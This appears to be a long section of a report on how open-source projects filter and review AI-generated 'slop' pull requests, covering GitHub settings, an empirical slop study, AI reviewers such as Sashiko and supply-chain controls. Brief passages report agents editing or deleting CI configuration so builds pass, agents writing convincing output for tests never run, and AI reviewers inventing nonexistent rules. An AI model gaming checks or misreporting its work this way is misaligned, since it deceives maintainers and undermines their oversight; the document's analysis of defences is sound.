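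These filters all check a proxy for quality that a program can read quickly, so each stops some good changes and lets through some poor ones. Pull requests that maintainers have marked as slop give an idea of what the filters need to catch.

### 1,786 pull requests marked as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. They removed 173 false matches by hand, which left 1,786 pull requests to 76 projects from 1,074 accounts, dated July 2024 to July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed close to that in June and July.

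Of these pull requests, 97.9% closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours. This high rejection rate is expected, because maintainers had already called the work slop. Projects merged 11, and 27 were still open. Where GitHub showed who had closed a pull request, maintainers closed 90.0%, bots 5.9% and contributors 4.1%. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

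Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, supplied 454 pull requests, and click, a Python library for command-line programs, supplied 291, together 41.7% of the sample. The researchers read the discussions and classified the reasons maintainers gave, allowing several per pull request.

| Kind of reason | Examples | Times given by maintainers | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|---|
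| Fails a basic check | Broken build, no evidence of testing | 116 | 109 |
| Bad code | Doesn't fix the problem, may be malicious | 67 | 58 |
| Already done | Duplicate, issue already fixed | 106 | 63 |
| Ignores the project's context | Takes over someone else's issue, has no value | 158 | 117 |
| Unreasonable change | Too big, inconsistent, makes no sense | 244 | 206 |
| Breaks a project rule | AI policy, contribution guidelines | 242 | 189 |
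| The contributor | Suspicious profile, no replies | 102 | 84 |
| Personal judgement | "Looks AI", or objects to AI | 126 | 85 |
| No reason given | | 439 | 100 |

The paper's text describes most of the pull requests as closed or marked without a reason, but its count is 439, about a quarter of them. The two largest projects account for 339 of those. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one in ten. The researchers suspect maintainer fatigue, though a project may also have a policy of not replying to such submissions.

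A program could have checked about a quarter (288) of the 1,161 reasons maintainers stated: a breach of the contribution guidelines (88), a duplicate (76), missing evidence of testing (67), a broken build (42) and an issue that belonged to somebody else (15). Most of the others, such as a change that makes no sense (122) or has no value (92), need somebody who knows the project to judge them.

The sample probably misses much of the slop, since many maintainers close a bad pull request without labelling it. Maintainers also rely on judgement when they apply the label, and may give it to clumsy work by inexperienced people who used no AI. The researchers take some reassurance from the fact that only 4.1% of the contributors protested, but this is weak reassurance because a newcomer whose first pull request is closed in six hours may leave without protesting.

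### Who may submit, and how many changes at once

A GitHub project can turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access. GitHub added both options in February (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Turning pull requests off also hides existing ones, which suits a read-only copy of a project developed elsewhere. With the collaborator setting, everyone can still read and comment on pull requests. In June, GitHub added a similar option for issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). A project that uses both restrictions gets no slop pull requests or issues from outsiders, but users who find a bug cannot submit a fix or file a report there.

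In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou calls the February settings a kill switch. They block every change from a stranger, good or bad, but none from a collaborator's agent. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that they also don't stop trusted accounts from publishing malicious releases.

Caps on open pull requests are a milder filter. Since June, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests an account without write access can have open in a project at one time. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a contributor who reaches the limit must close or merge one before opening another. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user do. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors, and since August they have been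 able to set one limit for a whole organisation.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* offers statements from three maintainers as evidence that the caps work. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, is more willing to look at a pull request when its sender hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software on a Mac, says the feature lets the project keep outside contributions at a manageable level. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw, an AI agent, welcomes a ready-made tool because his project had to build its own anti-spam bots. GitHub gives no figures for submissions or review times before and after a project set a cap, so the evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim.

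The slop sample suggests that capping each sender's open pull requests has a limited effect on the number of bad submissions. Projects in the sample had an average of 15.88 different senders, so about 1,207 of the pull requests were a sender's first labelled submission to a project. The other 579, about a third, were repeat submissions by the same sender to the same project. A cap of one could have delayed at most those repeats, unless some senders also had unlabelled pull requests open.

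Even for repeat senders, a cap limits how many pull requests are open at once, not how many arrive over time. If the cap is two and maintainers close each bad pull request within six hours, one account can still send eight a day, and faster rejection lets it send more. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project has no effect on an account that submits to hundreds of projects at once, and says it is looking for ways to catch this.

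Caps are still useful against the heaviest senders, one of whom opened 52 of the labelled pull requests. They may also lead contributors to choose their best work, as GitHub argues, though nobody has tested that.

The bypass list takes work to maintain and can be a weakness. GRASS, a geographic information system, set a cap in August and left the list empty. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told the project's steering committee that the cap would then still apply if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account. On 28 October, GitHub began letting maintainers automatically exempt any account that is above a chosen age or has a chosen number of merged pull requests in the project, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article that cites GitHub's announcement. This matches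 plans GitHub had published earlier.

Maintainers can now also archive a pull request, which closes it, locks it and hides it from everyone except the project's administrators, the newsletter Main Branch reports. Archiving clears the list without deleting the record, but it will also make slop harder to study, because outsiders can't see archived pull requests. Seven pull requests disappeared from the slop sample while the researchers were still classifying it.

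### Issues, templates, tests and size

In February, GitHub was considering a setting that would require every pull request to link an issue. The rule would catch changes that nobody asked for, but 66.6% of the pull requests in the slop sample already linked an issue, so it would have stopped at most a third of them. An agent that starts from an issue can easily add the link. A stricter rule, which requires a maintainer to have assigned the issue to the sender, also catches people who take over somebody else's work. But maintainers then have to assign issues promptly, and a newcomer with a finished fix has to wait.

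A pull request template is a set of headings that the sender fills in, such as what changed and how they tested it. In the sample, 79 of the 160 reasons bots gave for closing or flagging pull requests were breaches of the contribution guidelines, most often a missing part of the template. Checking for a completed template catches people and agents that never looked at the instructions, but it misses any agent that did, because a language model can easily fill in a form. The answers can still help the maintainer who later reads them.

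Build and test results are the oldest automatic filter. They reliably catch code that doesn't compile or that breaks behaviour the tests cover, but they miss working changes that the project doesn't want. Agents can also get past the filter by tampering with it. Some pull requests in the slop sample edited the CI workflow or deleted its configuration to make the build pass.

Running a stranger's code is also risky. Main Branch explains that a GitHub workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` runs with the project's own token, secrets and access to its build cache. Such a workflow can safely check a description or add a label, but it should never run the submitted code. The attack on TanStack began with a mistake of this kind.

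Some projects ask for proof that the sender ran the change. The browser extension Refined GitHub has a bot that closes pull requests without such proof and sometimes asks for a screenshot or video. This catches people who forwarded an agent's output without trying it. However, a screenshot is hard to supply for a change with no visible effect, and an agent can write convincing output for tests it never ran. A project gets better evidence by running the sender's new tests itself on both the old code and the new. That would have exposed the uninformative tests in most of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues examined. This check doesn't work for documentation or for changes that aren't meant to alter behaviour.

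Size limits are popular but catch little slop. The median pull request in the slop sample changed 37 lines in two files, and about 95% changed fewer than 1,600 lines, so a limit at that level would have stopped about one in twenty. A few very large submissions make slop look bigger than it usually is. Raskin and colleagues compared their sample with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools and found the same medians of one commit and two files, so a limit low enough to catch typical slop would also block ordinary work.

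File limits are more useful because they target risky files. A project can hold any outside change to its CI settings, dependency lists or build scripts until a maintainer reviews it, even if it is one line long. This rule would have caught the edited workflows. Maintainers suspected malice in three of the sampled pull requests, for reasons such as a suspicious dependency or an unreadable binary file. Honest contributors sometimes need to change these files, so holding the change makes more sense than closing it. The rule can't cover code that never appears in a pull request, like the build change that activated the xz backdoor.

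### The account and the people who vouch for it

Account filters check the sender's history rather than the code. Common reasons the transformers bot gives for flagging include a new account and an unusually high number of projects copied within 24 hours. Across the slop sample, maintainers cited the sender's profile 82 times and bots 12 times, all 12 at transformers. Since April, GitHub (2026) has shown each contributor's role in the list of pull requests, so maintainers can choose which ones to open based on the sender.

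These signals catch accounts created last week to submit in bulk, but they miss old accounts. Neil describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before sending him changes. A rule based on account age would have treated that person as an established developer. The Kai Gritun agent quickly built a record of fixes, so it would probably have passed a check on the number of changes merged elsewhere.

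GitHub's own bug bounty is more lenient with newcomers. Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026) reports that since July researchers have needed a record of good reports, but newcomers can make up to four submissions while they build one. This gives good researchers a chance to prove themselves, though someone sending bad reports can still submit four from each account.

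Endorsement systems rely on a person's word instead of the contributor's record. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built Vouch, which lets people contribute only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. GitHub compares it to the trust ratings on Advogato, an early community site for developers, and to the chain of sign-offs in the Linux kernel. Endorsement stops nearly all mass submissions, because an agent can't submit anything until someone vouches for it, but it also stops strangers who find one bug, fix it properly and don't want to join a community. It was among the least popular of the 11 remedies in the practitioner survey.

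Newcomers used to earn an endorsement with a good first patch, but when a project requires endorsement, they can't send a patch until they have one. They need another way to show what they know, usually by discussing an issue, so these projects should keep their issues open to outsiders. Endorsement also gives no protection if an endorsed contributor turns out to be dishonest or loses control of their account.

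Some projects also share information about bad contributors. Danjou reports that people whom Ghostty bans for bad AI-generated code go on a public list that other projects use. This is an efficient way to stop someone who submits junk everywhere, but it also spreads mistakes, because one maintainer's wrong guess can shut a contributor out of projects that never saw the code.

### How many good changes a filter turns away

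Suppose a project receives 100 submissions, of which 25 are poor. That matches the Linux Foundation survey's estimate, which Carter reports. A filter catches 80% of the poor ones, which is 20, and wrongly flags 10% of the 75 good ones, which is 7.5. It flags 27.5 in all, and 27% of those are good. With *p* for the share of submissions that are poor, *c* for the share of poor ones caught and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

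```
good share of flagged = (1 − p) × f / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)
```

Account filters probably have a higher false-alarm rate for newcomers, because newcomers have no history. The table includes a hypothetical rate of 30% for them and also shows how the results change with the share of poor submissions.

| 100 submissions | Poor | Poor ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Good share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
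| All contributors, 10% false alarms | 25 | 20 | 7.5 | 27% |
| Newcomers, 30% false alarms | 25 | 20 | 22.5 | 53% |
| Newcomers, 30% false alarms, more poor work | 50 | 40 | 15 | 27% |
| All contributors, 10% false alarms, little poor work | 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |

If newcomers send poor work twice as often as others, 27% of the flagged submissions are again good, so a maintainer who spot-checks rejections would see nothing unusual. Yet a newcomer's good change is three times as likely to be rejected as a good change in the first row. A project can notice this only by comparing how often it rejects good work from each group.

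The last row matters if slop becomes less common, as it did in curl's security reports by April 2026. Then, if a project keeps the same filter it adopted when slop was common, most of what the filter rejects can be good work.

In the queue example with 36.8 arrivals a week, closing 27.5% of them unread would cut the average time in the system from 2.2 days to about half a day. The real gain would be smaller because maintainers already dismiss obvious slop faster than they review good work.

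The 80% and 10% are assumptions, and nobody has published measured rates for a filter that projects use. A test of simple signals found much worse rates. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from what was visible when a pull request opened whether the project would merge it. The inputs included the length of the title and description, the size of the change, the project's popularity and the time of day. The data came from AIDev, the 2025 collection, where projects had merged 91.8% of the pull requests.

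The best model scored 0.958 on F1, a measure that combines how many merged pull requests it finds with how often its "merged" predictions are right. A rule that always predicts "merged" scored 0.957. The published results make it possible to work out roughly what each method would flag among 1,000 pull requests:

| Method | Flagged, of 82 that projects rejected | Flagged, of 918 that projects merged |
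|---|---|---|
| Always predict "merged" | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, the best model by F1 | 3 | 2 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler model | 31 | 177 |

The random forest identifies almost none of the rejected pull requests. The logistic regression identifies 38% of them, but projects accepted 85% of the pull requests it flags. Changing the threshold would help a little. Given one merged and one rejected pull request at random, the random forest rates the merged one higher 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

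The inputs to these models did not include the meaning of the code or the sender's history, and many of the pull requests came from developers working in their own projects, so a better filter is surely possible. Description length was among the most useful inputs, and an agent can change it at will. The researchers recommend using such predictions only as advice. Some rejected pull requests had clear titles and small changes but contained logic errors. Other pull requests had vague descriptions and touched many files, but a maintainer accepted them quickly because the change was routine in that project.

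Maintainers can review flagged submissions instead of closing them automatically. In the first example, spending two minutes on each of the 27.5 flagged submissions takes 55 minutes and can rescue some of the 7.5 good ones. Maintainers can also move flagged submissions to the end of the queue, which delays the good changes but still lets them through if the queue empties.

### Judging the sender or judging the change

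Checks on the sender, such as the account's age or number of open pull requests, are faster than building and testing the change, and they don't run a stranger's code. Building and testing a large component can take hours of computer time per submission, though none of the maintainer's time. A project that receives hundreds of submissions at once may have to use sender checks to limit which ones it tests.

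Checks on the change are fairer to newcomers than checks on the account, because someone with a good first patch can quickly add a test or complete a template but can't make their account older. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says this is why its controls are optional.

Someone can get past an account-age rule by registering fifty accounts and waiting, which does nothing to improve the code. To pass a real test, an agent has to produce code that does what the test requires, which is part of what the project wanted. This holds only if the project controls the test, since an agent that can rewrite the tests or the CI settings can pass without improving anything. Among the sender signals, a merged pull request in the same project is the hardest to fake, because a maintainer had to accept the work.

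Pipeline Mag argues that open source has settled on judging the sender, and that this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The evidence for the first claim is thin. Only 102 of the 1,161 reasons maintainers gave in the slop sample (9%) concerned the contributor, and the profile-based bot appeared in one project. Some of the unexplained closures may also have been because of the contributor. The concern about newcomers is better founded, since GitHub's exemptions favor accounts that already have a history.

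A project can use the sender's history to limit how many changes they may have open, and judge the change itself when deciding whether to accept it. GitHub's cap works this way if maintainers set it at two or three, because a stranger can still send a first fix. A bot that rejects a change should give a reason the sender can check and a way to try again. When Electron's bot closes a pull request as slop, its message invites the contributor to resubmit if the closure was a mistake.

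## Reviewing, approving and releasing the changes that remain

Somebody still has to read, accept and publish the changes that pass a project's filters. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has. Maintainers can't read everything with equal care, so they first have to decide which changes to read most closely.

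### Matching review to risk

Careful review is most valuable where a fault would do a lot of harm and automatic checks would probably miss it. The amount of review needed also depends on the project. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application have different problems. The numbers in the table below don't come from a standard, but they are a reasonable starting point for a foundational component. The approval counts exclude approval by the author of the change.

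| Change | Tests before approval | Approvals | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix | The documentation builds and its links work | 1 | Any maintainer |
| Ordinary bug fix | Full test suite, plus a new test that fails on the old code | 1 | Somebody who knows that part of the code |
| New or updated dependency | Full test suite, plus a check of who publishes the package | 1 | A maintainer with publishing rights |
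| Parser change (code that reads outside input) | As for a bug fix, plus fuzzing and a time limit on very long inputs | 2 | One must know the parser |
| CI settings or release script | A trial run without real credentials | 2 | Both must have publishing rights |

Maintainers should sort changes by the files they touch, because the sender writes the description and can make it misleading. The xz attacker disguised harmful code as a test file, so maintainers should review binary test files as carefully as release scripts until somebody can recreate them from a known source.

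Sorting changes by risk doesn't have to increase total review time. Suppose a project receives 40 changes a week and spends half an hour on each, or 20 hours in total. If it instead spends 5 minutes on each of 24 documentation fixes, 30 minutes on each of 12 ordinary fixes, and has two people each spend 90 minutes on each of 4 risky changes, the total is still 20 hours, but each risky change gets three hours of review instead of half an hour.

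Small projects find the second approval hard to get, and a sole maintainer can't get even one independent approval for their own changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework from OpenSSF, originally required review by two trusted people. SLSA 1.0, released in 2023, left that requirement for a later version. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the parts that developers found hard to put into practice.

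### What AI reviewers do

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, often with some of the surrounding code, and comments on it. GitHub's Copilot reviewer comments on individual lines, summarizes the change and suggests edits. It looks for bugs, security weaknesses and breaches of coding standards. Older tools called linters also check coding standards. They are more predictable because they apply fixed rules, but they can't tell whether code does what its author intended.

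Help Net Security reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to vet incoming changes, usually to summarize them or look for logic errors. Osmani has coding agents sort pull requests for his popular projects. In both cases, a person still decides what to merge.

### What changed after maintainers adopted Copilot's reviewer

GitHub released its AI reviewer as a public preview on 26 February 2025, and maintainers began using it at different times. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) uses these different starting dates in a difference-in-differences study. It covers about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026, in 3,937 Python repositories with at least 100 stars. Of the 2,591 maintainers in the study, 689 used the reviewer at some point.

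| Measure, per maintainer and month | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Of these, from human accounts | +8% |
| Of these, from bot accounts | +5% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |

Most of the rise in human pull requests came in the first month. Their number then returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while bot pull requests kept rising.

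The study also measured how quickly projects merged each change. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was 4.2% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. Copilot-reviewed pull requests from bots were 21.5% less likely to be merged than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed. For a change of average size, review by Copilot was associated with a 15.7% higher merge rate, and this advantage shrank by about 2% with each doubling of the added lines.

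These results have several weaknesses. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because their projects were getting busier. The study interprets the rises in human and bot pull requests as more submissions, but it counted the pull requests that maintainers reviewed, so the rises could also come from maintainers using the tool to clear old backlogs. It also compares bots' pull requests with everything Copilot had not reviewed, including work by people, and bots' changes may take longer to merge with or without Copilot. In one robustness check, the printed standard error is larger than the estimate, although the table marks the estimate as highly significant.

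Only 13 of the study's 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of the pull requests. The other bots follow fixed rules, for example to update dependencies. The study also counts a coding agent that works through a person's account as human. It is therefore weak evidence about how AI review affects agent-written changes, though it is good evidence that maintainers handled more work after adoption.

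### Why faster reviews can add up to more work

A maintainer's total load depends on the number of changes as well as on the time each one takes, and an AI reviewer also creates work because somebody has to check its findings:

```
load = submissions × (reading time + findings × time to check a finding)
```

Suppose a project receives 100 submissions a month and spends 30 minutes reading each. An AI reviewer cuts the reading time to 22 minutes, but each of its findings takes 3 minutes to check. Quicker feedback also attracts 10% more submissions, as the Copilot study suggests.

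| | Submissions | Minutes per submission | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| AI reviewer, 2 findings each | 110 | 28 | 51 |
| AI reviewer, 4 findings each | 110 | 34 | 62 |

In the second row, each review is faster, but the total time still rises slightly because there are more submissions. If submissions had stayed at 100, the tool would have saved more than three hours.

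The result depends on who checks the findings. If the reviewer sends them to the contributor first, the contributor can fix real faults before a maintainer looks. But a newcomer may not be able to tell real faults from false ones. Contributors who accept every comment will submit more versions, and each new version needs another review.

### Sashiko in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel project has published more about its AI reviewer than most core projects. Gushchin (2026) announced the reviewer, Sashiko, on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists, and at launch it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Sashiko's own description compares it to a team of specialists who cover a change's design, security, use of memory and other resources, and whether parts that run at the same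 time can interfere with each other.

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had traced to a particular earlier change. It found 53% of them when it reviewed those changes, up from just over 30% a couple of months before. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, since he chose only bugs that had got into the kernel. The test shows that Sashiko adds something to human review, but it didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Sashiko would miss, so it doesn't support replacing human reviewers.

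False findings are harder to count. Gushchin judged from the reviews that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised too many minor points. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026), Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory management code, put Sashiko's hit rate at about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the reviewers in that area, objected that this was the rate per review, not per finding. The difference is large because reviews often contain several findings: bexelbie extracted 466 from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 each. If 60% of such reviews contain at least one real bug, and each finding is equally likely to be right, only about a third of the findings are right.

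bexelbie's own question was how many findings concern old bugs that the author of the patch did not write. About 9% explicitly did, and they were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A contributor who receives such a review has to decide whether to fix somebody else's bug. LWN reports that Morton expects submitters to read and answer Sashiko's reviews.

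The networking developers had a worse experience. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, wrote on 14 April that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews. This is his estimate, from a message he himself called a rant, but some of what he reported is measured:

| Networking mailing list, against the 6.18 release cycle | |
|---|---|
| Messages per day | 318, up 21% |
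| People taking part | 874, up 12% |
| Changes reviewed by somebody from another company | 42.9%, the lowest recorded |
| Versions per patch | Up 10% |

Kicinski also thought that most of the bugs Sashiko found had nothing to do with the patch in question. bexelbie's 9% is much lower, but it comes from the memory management list and counts only findings whose wording shows that the bug is old. The reviews were public at once, so some contributors reacted to them immediately and often added incorrect suggestions to their patches. Red Hat engineers told driver developers to expect many rounds, citing one driver that had gone through 43 versions, and warned that early submissions would get no feedback beyond Sashiko's.

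Invented facts take the most time to check. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, describes how Sashiko confidently reports violations of hardware rules that don't exist. These reports are plausible enough that a maintainer has to open the specification to disprove them, and Tabba considers them worse than missed bugs. The model fills gaps in the written guidance it receives about each part of the kernel with invented rules. Tabba proposes that each guide should have a named owner, cite the specification for every claim and come with real patches that test its rules. Better guidance would not remove every error, since a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

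By August the networking maintainers were running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). In November Stoakes gave up several of his reviewing duties because of the volume of work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes his estimate that about half of what he saw was slop. But in the same month Torvalds passed on a report from the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, that AI-written fixes there had overtaken bug reports. He thought most other areas had not reached that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

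### Why the reviewer may miss what the author missed

If a model has wrongly learned that a library function returns an empty value when it fails, when it actually raises an error, the model's code will check for the empty value. The same model will probably accept that check when it reviews the code. A different model may have learned the correct behavior, but models trained on much the same public code can share the mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

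Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written, and ran 900 reviews. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair's gain over two reviews by the other company's best model was not statistically significant, so the second model may have helped because it was a good reviewer, not because it was different. Planted errors are also an imperfect test because the Claude model did not make them itself.

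In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on mistakes made by models. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles, and a second read each solution and could rewrite it without running it.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

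GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions when it reviewed them, so self-review can help. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. A second model from another company can therefore make solutions worse if it is a weaker reviewer. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. In a real project, a maintainer could also reject a bad rewrite.

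A project that runs several models on each change has to decide what to do when they disagree. In Song's data, the reviewers from the two companies both found only 41% of the errors that at least one of them found. A project that reports only what both models agree on will get fewer false alarms but discard more than half of the real findings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines how wrong approvals concentrate on particular types of bug. A project can't correct this by asking the same model again.

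### What tests, fuzzing and static analysis add

These checks don't depend on a model's opinion of the code. For a library that reads text, like word-wrap, they would work as follows:

| Check | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers | Inputs that nobody thought of |
| Fuzzing | Feeds the program large numbers of random or altered inputs until it crashes or hangs | Wrong answers that cause no crash, unless somebody has written a rule for detecting them |
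| Static analysis | Searches the code for known dangerous patterns, such as a regular expression that can take far too long | Faults that match no known pattern |

If the same model writes both the code and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. In the earlier example, a test that simulates the failure with an empty value will pass. The expected answer should therefore come from another source, such as the specification or a user's bug report. Fuzzing helps because its inputs don't depend on anyone's idea of how the code works, and a crash needs no interpretation.

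Automated bug reports do create work for developers. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) examined 5,043 bugs reported by syzbot, which continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. About two-thirds were easy to fix. The hardest 1% needed a median of 74 changed lines in five files and took 249.5 days. Developers wrote more than one version of the fix for 1,099 of the bugs, and in about a quarter of those cases an earlier version was incorrect.

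Tests also add code that someone has to maintain. On 24 November Torvalds accepted a 41,197-line update to ext4, a widely used Linux file system. Ted Ts'o, who maintains ext4, had included the new tests partly to make AI-generated fixes safer to validate. About 38,000 of the changed lines were in test files, roughly eleven for every line changed elsewhere. Torvalds objected to receiving such a large update late in a release cycle, according to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026). He also said that a fix for a subtle bug can easily contain another one, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

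### Controls between merging and users

An attacker who can publish a release without code review can bypass it. Five controls protect this last stage, and each covers only some of the three properties.

| Control | What it does | Property it addresses | A case it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Nobody can add code to the main line of development without a pull request and passing tests | Low-quality, and unvetted if it also requires approval | OVHcloud, where the attacker changed release files and not the source |
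| Second approver | A second person must accept a change or release | Unvetted, and malicious if the attacker controls only one account | Changes that the second person approves without reading |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | The registry gives the release process a key that expires within minutes | Malicious | TanStack, whose own release process published the malware |
| Provenance attestation | A signed record shows which source and build process produced the release | Malicious, if the attacker tampered with the files after the build | Harmful code already in the source |
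| Waiting period | Users install a release only after it has been public for some days | Malicious, and sometimes low-quality | xz, which nobody suspected for 34 days |

On GitHub, an administrator can usually switch off branch protection, so in a project where both maintainers are administrators, branch protection stops accidents and attackers with limited access, but not somebody who has taken over a maintainer's account.

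Short-lived credentials would have kept the Shai-Hulud worm from getting much of what it stole. If a developer keeps a publishing token on a laptop for a year, a thief can steal and use it at any time that year. With trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI both offer, the registry verifies the project's CI system and issues a temporary key for each release, so the maintainers don't need a permanent one. They also have to delete the old tokens, or the worm can still use them.

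An attestation shows where a release came from and not whether its code is good. A library full of bugs can have a perfect one. So could malware that an attacker got into the source, or that a project's own release process built, as happened at TanStack. SLSA version 1.0 describes four levels of assurance, Tamanna and colleagues explain:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the project built the release.
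- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record.
- Level 3 also requires that builds can't influence one another and that build steps can't reach the signing key.

In the TanStack attack, an outsider's build left a tainted file that the release build then used, which is the kind of problem SLSA level 3 addresses. Tamanna and colleagues sorted 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA from before October 2023, and 901 of them concerned how complicated it was to set up. Registries have since built attestation into their publishing tools, so setup is probably easier now. Attestations still protect only users who check them or whose package manager does.

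Downstream users control the waiting period. In the exposure formula, a wait of *w* days replaces *D* with *D* − *w*, and nobody is exposed if somebody withdraws the release during the wait. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of Tensorlake, TanStack and Agent Framework, and protected Grafana Labs' build machines. A seven-day wait would have cut the share exposed to xz in the illustration only from 97% to 93%. It would not have helped OVHcloud's users, because the attacker replaced files in releases that were already old.

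Waiting also delays security fixes, so users need an exception for those. An attacker can try to exploit that exception by labeling a malicious release a security fix. If everybody waits, bugs that only real use reveals will take longer to find. A short delay works better against malware than against ordinary mistakes, because security scans look for malware.

### Who pays for review

AI companies have paid for much of the kernel's automatic review. According to Gushchin's announcement, Google provides the computing for Sashiko and has transferred ownership of the project to the Linux Foundation. Sashiko is open source and works with several companies' models, so another sponsor could run it if Google stopped paying. Hackaday reports that the networking maintainers got a budget from Meta for their reviews.

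This support pays for model use but not for the hours maintainers spend checking the results. Kicinski welcomed the companies' sponsorship in April but wrote that the existing prompts already used up the whole budget. He wanted better tools, including MCP servers, to help the models investigate suspected bugs more efficiently, but nobody had time to build them with 150 patches arriving on a typical working day. The companies also have a commercial interest in projects relying on their models, which is a reason to prefer tools that can switch between suppliers.

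A small project can probably afford to use a model for review. In Xiang and colleagues' test, a review by Claude added about 25 cents to the cost of each puzzle. Reviewing a change to a large codebase costs more because the model has to read the surrounding code. Copilot's reviewer is part of a paid subscription. For most small projects, the main limit is still the maintainer's time.

### An order of work for a two-person project

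Two maintainers can adopt most of these measures without outside money. The effort estimates are rough and assume a library on GitHub that already has some tests.

| Step | Effort | Property it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a waiting period of a few days for the project's own dependencies, except for security fixes | Minutes | Malicious |
| 2. Turn on phishing-resistant login for both accounts and remove publishing rights nobody uses | Under an hour | Malicious |
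| 3. Protect the main branch, require passing tests, and block changes to published releases | About an hour | Low-quality and malicious |
| 4. Publish only from CI with short-lived credentials and an attestation, then delete the old tokens | An afternoon | Malicious |
| 5. Require the other person's approval for CI settings, release scripts, dependencies and parser code | An hour or two a week | Unvetted |
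| 6. Ask for a test that fails on the old code with every bug fix | A few minutes per change | Low-quality |
| 7. Fuzz the code that reads outside input | A day or two, then the time to fix what it finds | Low-quality |
| 8. Try an AI reviewer for a month | A few hours, then the time to check its findings | Low-quality and unvetted |

The first four steps need little regular work once they are done. Step 5 is the first that takes time every week, so it covers only the riskiest files. When one of the two maintainers writes a change, only the other can approve it, so the project can reach the two approvals in the earlier table only for changes from outsiders. The project also needs a rule for when one maintainer is on holiday. For example, the other could release an urgent security fix alone, as long as the absent maintainer reads it on returning.

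During the trial in step 8, the maintainers should note how many findings were right and how long the wrong ones took to disprove. At first, only the two maintainers and the contributor should see the comments, so that newcomers don't act on false ones in public. If disproving the wrong findings takes more time than the right ones save, the maintainers can switch the reviewer off and try again with a newer model.
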